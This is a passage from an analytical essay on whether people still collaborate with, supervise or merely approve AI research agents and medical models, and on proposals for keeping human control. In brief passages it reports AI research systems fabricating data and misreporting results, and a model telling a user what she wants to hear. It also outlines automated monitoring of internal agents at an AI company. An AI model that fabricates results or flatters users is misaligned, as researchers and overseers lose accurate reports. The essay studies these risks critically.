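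Another sign is that only the owner has the records. Outsiders can check OpenAI's Lean code on their own, but they need the company's help to find out whether a customer's drafts contributed to the proof. A hospital should keep its own record of what the software recommended, what the doctor did and how the patient fared, because missing records, unlike lost skills, cannot be recovered later.

The last sign is the lack of a working alternative. A second supplier counts as one only if people can switch to it before the interruption does serious harm, and if its model makes different mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found that rival models sometimes give identical answers, which is a reason to check for shared mistakes by testing the replacement on real cases. An older procedure also counts if staff can still carry it out by hand.

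A community can recover from any one of these losses as long as it keeps the other means of recovery. Experts can repeat a trial whose records have been lost, though it may take years, and good records can help new people learn a skill that has been lost. A hospital with neither experts nor records has to rely on its supplier's claims about how well the software works, and if there is only one supplier, it cannot compare answers from two. Governments could still step in, for instance by forcing the company to open its records, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that they might not, because a government that relied on the same systems would have lost some of its power to act.

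## Whether joint work remains collaboration

Even when a hospital has experienced doctors, complete records and a second supplier, the doctors' part in a decision may be a formality. Premise 5 is that the human part in joint work generally becomes a formality that no longer affects the result.

### Four conditions

To test this, "collaboration" needs a definition that joint work can fail. A person and a model collaborate if they meet four conditions:

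1. They work towards the same result.
2. Each changes its contribution in response to the other's.
3. Each can object to the other's contribution, and a good objection can change the result.
4. Without the human part, the result would be different.

A model can meet the first condition without having desires. The condition is not met if a researcher asks for a fair summary of the evidence and the model instead produces the summary she is most likely to approve.

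The fourth condition is harder to test than it looks. A model may word its answer differently each time it runs, so removing the human part has to change the result by more than that variation. The test also has to include mistakes by the model, like the simulated cases that would catch doctors' blind approval. And if two people would each have caught the same mistake, removing only one of them changes nothing, so a tester should remove the whole human part.

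Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with collaboration:

| | Each responds to the other | Person can object | Model can object | Result changes without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool use** | Model only follows instructions | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Supervision** | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes | When she steps in |
| **Sign-off** | No | Only on paper | No | No |
| **Collaboration** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

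People can stay in control of work that falls short of collaboration. A statistician, for example, does not collaborate with her calculator, but she keeps control of her work. Of the four arrangements, only sign-off fits premise 5.

### Editing a model's draft

Suppose a researcher asks a model to draft the discussion section of a paper on blood thinners. The draft concludes that the newer drug is safer for older patients. She shortens the sentences, replaces some words and adds two references. The published section sounds like her but makes the same claims as the model's draft.

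Another researcher gets the same draft and objects that one of the trials excluded people with kidney disease. The model replies that a second trial included them. She checks, finds that it had only forty such patients, and limits the conclusion to people with healthy kidneys. This exchange meets all four conditions, although she may have changed fewer words than the first researcher did. Counting edits is therefore a poor test of collaboration. A better test is to compare the claims in the first and final drafts, ideally including some first drafts that contain a known mistake.

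In *Human-AI collaboration or obedient and often clueless AI in instruct, serve, repeat*, Saqr, Misiejuk and López-Pernas (2025) found little of this kind of exchange between students and AI. They studied 122 conversations that 49 students had with language models during a network science course at a European university. The students had to get a model to produce data for a network with particular features, such as a trade network in which one country is more central than all the others.

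The researchers labelled the students' prompts by function. Every conversation contained an instruction, and 98% contained a specification, such as the number of links. Students explicitly disagreed with the model in 20% of conversations and explicitly agreed in 6%. In 19% of conversations, they gave an instruction, some context and a specification, and then stopped. The longest conversations contained more disagreement, as students kept asking for things the model had failed to deliver. Saqr and colleagues call the overall pattern "instruct, serve, repeat".

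The assignment partly explains the pattern, because it told students to generate data with a model, a task that encourages them to give the model instructions. The labels also covered only the students' side, so they cannot show whether a model ever raised a useful objection.

Collaboration failed here, but the students lost little control. They chose the network, set its features and complained when the data did not fit, so the data set depended on them. The conversations that ended after one round are more worrying because some of those students may have accepted the data without checking it, though the model may also have got it right the first time.

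### Confirming a diagnosis

Suppose a model analyses a recording of a patient's heartbeat. The recording looks normal to his physician, but the model diagnoses probable episodes of irregular heartbeat and recommends a blood thinner. She confirms the diagnosis, although she cannot see what the model has detected.

A diagnostic model serves the same aim as the doctor who uses it, but she has no grounds for objecting to a diagnosis if she cannot understand how the model reached it. If all she does is confirm such diagnoses, her signature adds nothing, because the patients would get the same treatment without her. She might still contribute by noticing that a recording belongs to another patient, or by asking the patient to wear a monitor for two weeks, which would test the diagnosis without requiring her to understand the model.

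People who overrule a model may do worse than if they had agreed with it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people and AI did alone and together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points.

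The average combines two opposite results. The combination did better than either people or the AI alone, by 0.46 standard deviations, when people outperformed the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, when the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe the work of a team that used the same design for several tasks. In two of them, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds in pictures were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The physician with the normal-looking recording is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews.

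Removing the people from the hotel task would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%. Contrary to premise 5, their contribution made a difference, but it made the result worse. This gives a hospital a reason to make premise 5 true, by telling its doctors to stop overruling the model or by leaving them out.

Most of these experiments involved little collaboration. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, people received the AI's input and then made the final decision, so the AI could not answer an objection. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than for tasks that involved choosing between options. On creative tasks, the combination outperformed the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.19 standard deviations, although this estimate used only 34 results and could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks had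 better results because they contain both routine parts, which suit AI, and parts that need human insight.

Few of those experiments used generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and falls to 0.20 without the outliers.

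Better models will not necessarily close this gap. A stronger model helps its user, but it also does better alone, so the combination has to beat a higher standard. The review covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the experiments probably used models weaker than those of late 2026. The combination did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for future experiments, because they compared many features of the studies and some would look important by chance.

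The experiments may also underestimate people, because participants had little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on whether participants had been right.

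When the AI explained its answers, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations if participants got feedback, but fell short by 0.31 if they did not. Explanations seem to help mainly when people can find out whether to believe them. The 0.30 figure is uncertain because it comes from 24 results, and the true value could be slightly negative. No study had deliberately varied the feedback.

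If Berger and colleagues are right, the hospital might help the physician learn which of the model's diagnoses to doubt by telling her which patients turned out to have an irregular heartbeat. But doctors often do not find out, because patients move away, or take the drug and never have the stroke it was meant to prevent.

### Setting the question

In the third case, a team chooses a question and AI agents do the rest. The 2026 review is itself an example. The three researchers published their search strategy, criteria and planned main analyses in advance. Agents then screened 15,495 records, looked for the full text of 2,403 papers, kept 420 and extracted the numbers from those papers.

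The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages, and a model from a different company rechecked other samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no incorrect numbers, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If 5% of the papers contained a wrong number, a random sample of 30 would still include none of those papers about one time in five.

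The researchers' choice of criteria clearly affected this result. Admitting unpublished studies, for example, would have produced a different set of papers and probably a different figure. The researchers could also object to what the agents did, because they had carried out a similar review two years earlier and knew what a plausible answer looked like. But the agents had no role in choosing the criteria, so the researchers were supervising them rather than collaborating with them, and kept most of their control.

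The same arrangement would become mere sign-off if the team had never done such a review. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes how the computer scientist Nihar Shah and colleagues tested two AI systems that carry out research projects. One of them, the AI Scientist-v2, reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100% on a task where the researchers had added enough noise to make such scores impossible. Both systems had apparently sometimes invented data and then reported using the original data. Shah's team knew the scores were wrong because they had prepared the data set. A team that had supplied only a question might have published the scores.

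The importance of the human contribution also depends on how much the team specifies in its question. A request to estimate one effect under fixed criteria leaves the agents few choices. If a team asks for "something interesting about blood thinners", the agents choose the problem, the method and the standard of success, and the team contributes little more than the topic.

### Research inside AI companies

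The companies that build the models have gone furthest with this third arrangement and have begun to publish figures about it, all self-reported. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

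Anthropic uses a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At the next level down, "collaborates", it does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels. None was at the top level, where AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use without human involvement.

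These labels describe how much of a task the AI does, so they do not correspond to the four conditions. Work at the "collaborates" level could be tool use if Claude only follows directions. Work at the "leads" level could involve either careful supervision or automatic sign-off.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, has criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence of this kind. It reviewed a February risk report that relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the company's models, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. That criticism does not directly apply to the new index, which Anthropic built from work records, but the company still decides which work counts as led by Claude.

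Anthropic reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August. One monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and software selects about 50 of the most serious cases for a person to see. People do other checking too, since researchers see what their own agents produce.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the human part matters. It covers tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and reports that over half of those OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. This does not establish that half the tasks would have failed without help, because an AI system did the classifying and an intervention may have been unnecessary. A large minority of the successful tasks involved no intervention.

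OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That small fraction is weaker evidence of human control than it seems, because planning takes few words and one sentence suggesting what to try next can determine a month's work.

People's share of the work may shrink further because they are slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The company cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps only until another step limits the overall speed. Suppose a team spends 80 hours writing code and 20 hours reviewing it. If agents cut the writing to 8 hours, the job takes 28 hours, and review makes up 71% of it. If the team then produces five times as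 much code, it needs 100 hours of review.

The team can let the code wait for review, or it can spend less time reviewing each change. Competition favours quicker reviews, and supervision can turn into mere approval without anyone deciding to give up control. The Next Web does not report how thoroughly Anthropic's staff now review code, so it is unclear how far this has happened there.

### Who gets the credit

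How people assign credit for joint work shows how much they value the human contribution. Undark reports that a company, Autoscience Institute, submitted four papers by its AI system, Carl, to an AI conference, and that reviewers accepted three without knowing that Carl was an AI system. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees. Without a record of who chose the problems and who rejected which results, a reader cannot tell whether these people collaborated with Carl, supervised it or only submitted its papers.

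Robin, a system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, is a harder case. It searched the literature, identified a possible drug for a condition that causes vision loss, proposed experiments to test it and analysed the data. Someone else presumably ran the experiments. There would have been no data without that work, and perhaps nobody would have tested the drug for years if Robin had not identified it. The fourth condition can only identify contributions that deserve no credit, and both of these pass it, so it cannot determine how to divide the credit between them.

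Responsibility is easier to assign than credit, because a person can accept it for work she did not do. Vaccaro and colleagues take full responsibility for a review in which agents read nearly all the papers, so readers know whom to ask about a mistake. But taking responsibility, like the physician's signature, does not by itself make someone a contributor.

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, doubts that such systems take part in science. He told Undark that science is a shared practice of interpretation and negotiation that depends on the researchers and their values, and that a predictive model captures only a small part of it. His argument is a good reason not to list Carl as a colleague, but it does not show that the people around Carl contributed much to the three accepted papers.

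### Followers, new thinkers or a passing stage

Saqr and colleagues conclude from their students' conversations that current language models are designed as followers, not partners. Developers train them to carry out instructions, and companies' standing instructions often stress user satisfaction and compliance. On this view, the model does not meet the third condition, because it avoids disagreement and so cannot contest anything.

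This fits the students well but research agents less well. An agent that works for eight hours from a short prompt makes hundreds of choices that the prompt did not cover. It may follow the prompt fully and still determine most of the result, much as a builder working from a one-page brief determines most of the house. Obedience therefore protects people only to the extent that they give detailed instructions or check the agent's choices. Saqr and colleagues are probably right that much everyday use is not collaboration, but the loss described in premise 5 could still occur.

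Others think that "partner" understates what happens. In *Vibe-Creation*, Levin (2026) argues that a person and a generative model together form a "Third Entity", which exists only while they work and produces ideas that neither could have had alone. The person rarely starts with a finished plan. Each answer from the model changes what she wants, and her next prompt reflects the change. Levin imagines Michelangelo designing his *David* this way. He asks for a quality such as vulnerability instead of directing each cut, and the whole figure changes in response.

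Levin rejects the idea of a partnership of equals because a model has no stake in the outcome and cannot answer for it, so responsibility stays with the person. Two milder theories from education keep the language of partnership. Zhai (2026), in *Generative AI User Experience*, describes a continuing negotiation over whom to believe, who does the thinking and who is accountable. Li and Zheng (2026), in *Generativism*, propose that learning increasingly consists of people and AI building knowledge together, step by step.

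Anyone who has written something long with a chatbot will recognize the process Levin describes, and it meets the second condition. His claim about a new entity is much harder to support. If a pair regularly had abilities that neither side had alone, it should do better than both, but in the experiments it does worse on average. The bird pictures are an exception, but a simpler explanation for them is that people knew when to ignore the AI. Levin could reply that choosing between fixed options is not the creative work he has in mind. The results for creative tasks are somewhat better, but not enough to establish a new kind of thinker.

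There is also a tension in Levin's account, in which the person gives up deliberate, step-by-step control and becomes less of an independent agent, yet remains responsible for the outcome. If her intentions come partly from the model's answers, she may feel that she directed the work when she mostly approved what it offered. To check, she could write down what she wants before the first prompt and compare it with what she ends up defending. She may have had good reasons to change her mind, so a difference would not prove that she had lost control, but she should be able to give those reasons.

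The remaining view is that collaboration is a stage on the way to research without people. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The trend in Anthropic's index is consistent with this view, as are the benchmark results in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In that benchmark, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

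However, reproducing a paper is much easier than deciding which paper is worth writing. The rise from 1% to 26% in Anthropic's index was a shift from close direction to looser supervision, and the company reports no fully autonomous work. The forecasts also come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Sakana AI, which makes the AI Scientist, expects people to "move up the food chain" instead of disappearing. Shah agrees that people will probably keep a role but told Undark it is unclear how much would be left for them to do.

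Of the three views, this one best fits the evidence from AI research, where people have consistently moved from doing the work towards directing and checking it. It is less convincing as a forecast for medicine, where someone still has to examine patients and run trials. Even if people stopped working alongside the agents, they could keep control by choosing the questions, testing the answers and deciding what to do with them, as the three researchers did with their review. This would still require enough people who could recognize a bad answer.

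## Proposals for keeping people in control

Most proposals for keeping people in control of knowledge production aim to protect one of four powers: to direct research, check its results, correct them, or decide how people use them. Few have any direct evidence to support them. Some need only a teacher or a journal editor to adopt them, while others would fail unless most AI companies took part.

### Directing research

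The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) warns that mathematicians may start choosing questions because a machine can handle them rather than because experts think they matter. It calls for public money for computing and for laboratories that study automated mathematics without industry funding or management. It also asks mathematicians to consider whether a small or non-proprietary tool would do, even if the result takes longer.

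Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI mostly where data is plentiful, which gives some support to the fear that AI will draw research towards the problems it can solve. A public laboratory that used the same models could drift the same way, so its staff would also have to choose their questions before considering which ones a model could solve. Governments and funders would have to pay for the laboratory, and they could not match the companies on many problems if each one costs millions of dollars, as Navier–Stokes did.

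People might also keep directing research by learning what the models have learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that became extremely strong at chess by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for concepts that were rare in human games but that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

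Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Chess is also a favourable case, because a position fits on one board and nobody doubts that AlphaZero plays well. A mathematician who wanted to learn the ideas in the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof would find this much harder. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, so researchers would need the company's cooperation unless its model were open. Still, the method could give people new understanding, while most other proposals only protect the understanding they already have.

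### Checking results

Marchal and colleagues want AI agents to earn trust through competence, openness to being proved wrong, and intellectual honesty. To show competence, an agent would have to pass tests supervised by experts in a field before its developer released it widely. It would also have to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its knowledge up to date. For example, after learning that a journal had retracted a drug trial, an agent should also change any recommendation based on that trial.

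An agent is open to being proved wrong if it states its claims in a way that someone could refute. For example, its report to a guideline panel would list the trials it used, the weight it gave each one, and the evidence that would overturn its conclusion. An honest agent would state the limits of its knowledge, look for evidence against its own conclusions, and revise them when it found some.

Developers cannot yet build such an agent reliably. Marchal and colleagues cite evidence that current models tend to be overconfident, and that the reasoning they print may not be how they reached the answer. They also cite a study in which explanations made some users rely on a system too much. They hope researchers will learn to trace a model's actual computations, but concede that the methods may not work on the largest models. A panel should first insist that the report list its trials and show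 its calculation, because the panel could open the trials and repeat the calculation even if the model's account of its reasoning were false.

Longer reports take longer to read, and a company that profits from keeping users happy may not want its product to challenge them. Marchal and colleagues suggest a market with independent tests and clear labels, where people can choose between models that take different approaches to challenging users. This would help people who want to be challenged, but probably not those who most need it.

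A report that invites criticism does not help a reader who can no longer criticize it. Kuhn and colleagues address this problem with AIRIS (AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems), a framework for dividing an inquiry between a person and a model. The model can handle routine work such as formatting, while the person does the reasoning that builds their understanding and has the final say on what to accept.

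AIRIS has five "operators", or things a person does to keep thinking for herself. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate them with a student who wants to know why a projectile travels farthest when launched at 45°:

1. Anticipate: before she opens the model, she writes down a prediction and a reason for it.
2. Interrogate: she asks the model to derive the equation for the range and compares the derivation with her own reasoning.
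3. Reflect: she looks for differences and notices that the range depends on sin(2θ), where θ is the launch angle. This is largest when 2θ is 90°.
4. Integrate: she draws a graph of range against angle and finds the maximum.
5. Synthesize: she explains the result in her own words.

The student need not go through all five operators every time. A teacher, a program or the student herself would watch for warning signs and respond with the operator that fits. These signs include being much more confident than her results on short tasks without AI justify, consulting the model before forming any idea of her own, and submitting its answer without pausing to evaluate it.

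Kuhn and colleagues present AIRIS as a theory with six testable predictions. They do not report testing the whole theory, but they cite experiments relevant to parts of it. In randomized trials by Liu and others, people who had worked with AI did worse after losing access to it, and skipped problems about twice as often as people who had never had it, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Of those with AI, 61% had used it mainly to get solutions, and their unaided scores fell below their scores on an initial test. The 27% who had used it for hints and clarification improved. The two groups had similar initial scores, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in motivation.

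Pi and others tested the order of work more directly and found that learners who looked for their own errors before getting AI feedback learned more than those whose errors the AI found for them. In an experiment by K. Bauer and others, participants who saw a prediction program make mistakes early on relied on it less. When the researchers took it away, these participants did about as well as people who had never used it. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that software should make its fallibility visible and sometimes require people to work without it. However, the experiment by Bauer and others did not use generative AI, and chance determined who saw the early mistakes.

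The main drawback of AIRIS is the effort it requires, though that effort is also how it is supposed to work. Software could watch for the warning signs, but it would also have to record what people do, and they might come to depend on its prompts. Kuhn and colleagues therefore prefer a program that shows learners the signs and lets them respond. They designed AIRIS for individuals and consider extending it to groups the most important next step. A guideline panel would need that extension, because each member may assume that someone else has checked the model's work.

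Hila asks institutions to set standards for when a belief is justified. A doctor may believe that a drug is safe because she understands the evidence, or because a reliable source told her so. Hila accepts both justifications but argues that only the first produces knowledge, and that people have a duty within their own field to understand the reasons or, failing that, to assess the source. A medical society could apply this by requiring at least one panel member to explain each recommendation without AI's help.

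Hila proposes action at three levels. Individuals would learn when using a model helps or harms their understanding. Institutions, especially public libraries, would establish norms by approving of good uses and disapproving of bad ones. Organizations and legislatures would ban some harmful uses or require models to steer people away from them. Hila only sketches the institutional level, and bases it on people's general tendency to follow norms, not on a trial of any particular norm.

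The incentive to understand weakens as models improve, which Hila calls the performance–reasoning trade-off. Institutions would therefore have to enforce the norm most firmly when models were at their best and the norm seemed least necessary. Hila allows that the problem might partly correct itself, because people would have new reasons to think for themselves if reliable knowledge stopped growing. By then, however, few people might be left to teach them.

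Disclosure is an easier way to help reviewers check a result. Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to describe the tools and computing power they used, give precise references and supply a formal proof where feasible. They also suggest that professional bodies require a human description of the central arguments in a machine-made proof, which would help catch the mismatches that formal verification misses. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) goes further and calls for journals and conferences in the mathematical sciences to make detailed disclosure compulsory.

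He discloses in his own essay that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, recall words and help compile the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. A reviewer who read this would know to check the precedents and references first. Such a note takes minutes to write, but it depends on the author to report accurately, and many ICML reviewers admitted breaking that conference's rules on AI.

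### Correcting errors

To correct an error, people need to know where it came from and where it has spread. Marchal and colleagues propose that every agent carry a digital credential that identifies its owner, its model version and its main training data. Agents would sign their outputs and record their requests to each other in a tamper-proof log with a standard format. If a hospital found a wrong dose in its software, it could trace the dose back through each agent to the original trial report, then look for other documents that used that report. Developers would also publish a log of major changes to their models and retract outputs that turned out to be false.

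Parts of this system exist. C2PA, a technical standard for recording the origin of digital content, is gaining support but is far from universal. Marchal and colleagues warn that partial adoption could let people cast doubt on genuine content that lacks a label. A label also shows who made a claim but not whether it is true. Detailed records of who wrote what could help a government or company spy on people. Major developers would have to agree on a standard, and the records would have gaps if any of them refused.

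Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries", protected collections of basic scientific, historical and cultural knowledge that people have selected and checked. Libraries, universities and museums would maintain them, and people and models could check claims against them. If a false belief about a drug spread through articles and chatbots, a sanctuary might still contain the original trial data.

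A sanctuary preserves records but does not maintain people's skills. It also preserves any mistakes its curators missed, and nobody could correct them without those skills. In fields like medicine, it soon goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. Marchal and colleagues therefore want governments and private organizations to invest in academics, librarians, editors and journalists as well. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, less precise AI advice and better pooling of human knowledge would also help keep the shared stock of knowledge growing.

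### Deciding how people use results

Alper and colleagues want mathematicians to have more say over what companies do with their work. They propose publishing agreements that would let authors keep their papers out of training data. Professional bodies would offer sample contracts and legal help to mathematicians who work with companies, and companies would let their employees speak openly about corporate policies. Results would continue to appear in peer-reviewed publications, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement.

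These measures would have helped in several of the 2026 disputes. For example, a contract could have specified what OpenAI could do with Buckmaster's drafts. But a rule about published papers would not cover drafts that a researcher types into a chatbot, and one mathematician has little power to negotiate with a company with millions of customers. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions, so they also ask governments to strengthen authors' legal rights and regulate the industry.

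When the Leiden Declaration appeared in June, the secretary general of the International Mathematical Union announced the union's endorsement (Sorger, 2026). The declaration's website lists more than 2,600 signatories. According to its news page, several national mathematical societies, a new American institute for computer-aided mathematics and an editorial in *Nature* also backed it. On 1 August, OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with such concerns, including those who had signed.

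Endorsing a declaration takes little effort, however. By early December, the news page listed no journal or funder that had changed its rules in response, and no laboratory that had promised to follow the recommendations. Some may have done so without being listed, and many journals already had guidelines on AI. But in October OpenAI released manuscripts in its own repository, which hardly matched what the declaration had asked for.

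In *The Leiden Declaration*, a mathematician who blogs as profbachman objects that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. This is a fair criticism of some recommendations. For example, reserving authorship for people lets readers know whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't make a proof clearer. The criticism is less fair to the request for human descriptions of machine-made arguments, since these directly help readers understand the arguments.

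Marchal and colleagues want experts, teachers and community representatives to help set limits for decisions that affect the public. These groups would decide, for instance, how many factual errors are too many for an agent that works without supervision in medicine. They would also have a say over how AI systems use their communities' data and knowledge. This would take time, and would give people control only if a regulator could stop companies from selling agents that exceeded those limits.

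### Why competition rewards skipping the checks

All of these proposals face the objection that checking takes time, so people and companies that skip it will get ahead. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* quotes Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, who warns that inaccurate AI-written drafts are easy to produce and that others may build on their errors. A mathematician who spends a month checking one proof may lose a job to someone who submits ten unchecked ones.

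Good intentions may not be enough. Suppose a company that sells medical reports could catch every serious error by checking each report for 20 hours. Without this check, one report in twenty contains an error that does as much harm as the loss of 1,000 hours of work. The company bears only a tenth of that harm, through lost customers, and patients and hospitals bear the rest. By skipping the check, the company saves 20 hours per report and loses an average of 5, but the total harm averages 50 hours per report.

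Institutions can change what competition rewards. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would lose 50 hours by skipping the check, so it would do the check. A regulator or buyer can also refuse any report that has not been checked. Drug companies compete fiercely, but they all run trials because regulators will not approve a new drug without them. NeurIPS did something similar on a small scale when it rejected position papers over their use of AI before reviewers had to check them.

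Rules that require checks work only if someone can tell whether the checks took place. A regulator can inspect a trial's records, but a journal can't see whether an author read her own proof, so it can ask for something that is hard to produce without checking, such as a formal proof or an oral explanation. Journals and countries also compete, so a strict one may lose papers or companies to a lenient one. The rules are therefore most likely to last where a few gatekeepers control access to something everyone wants, as drug regulators do. AIRIS has no such gatekeeper outside schools and training programmes, where examiners can test people without AI.

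### If models become much better at checking

Some proposals would fail even with perfect enforcement if models were far better than people at checking. A panel whose objections were usually wrong could not use an agent's report to catch the agent's mistakes. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse on average than the AI alone. Disclosure would also be less useful, because a reviewer who knew where to look would still miss the error.

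Marchal and colleagues suggest that if agents come to know more than people in some fields, evaluators should judge an agent's reasoning by whether its claims are plausible, consistent and testable, instead of whether its answers match what people know. Plausibility would be a poor guide, since models can make false claims sound plausible. Testability would be much more useful, because a trial can expose a wrong prediction about a drug even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. Marchal and colleagues also suggest that a third agent could settle disagreements between two others. Its decisions might be accurate, but people would then depend on it, and it might share the other agents' mistakes.

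AIRIS would still help people understand results, but giving people the final say would no longer make the results more accurate. Kuhn and colleagues would still give people the final say, because someone has to be accountable for a claim and a model cannot be. But people who cannot judge an answer would then take the blame for it without having control over it. Hila's standards would not ensure accuracy either, since a panel member might explain a recommendation clearly and still be wrong about it.

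The proposals that don't rely on people judging better than models would hold up best. Signed records would still show which model produced a claim, and a contract could still limit what a company did with a researcher's drafts. Patients and doctors could still decide how much risk of bleeding they would accept to prevent a stroke, if they got honest estimates of both risks. Public laboratories could still choose their own questions, though they would need models as good as the companies' to answer them. Teaching people what models had learned would become more valuable, but would work only as long as people could learn the new concepts in a reasonable time.
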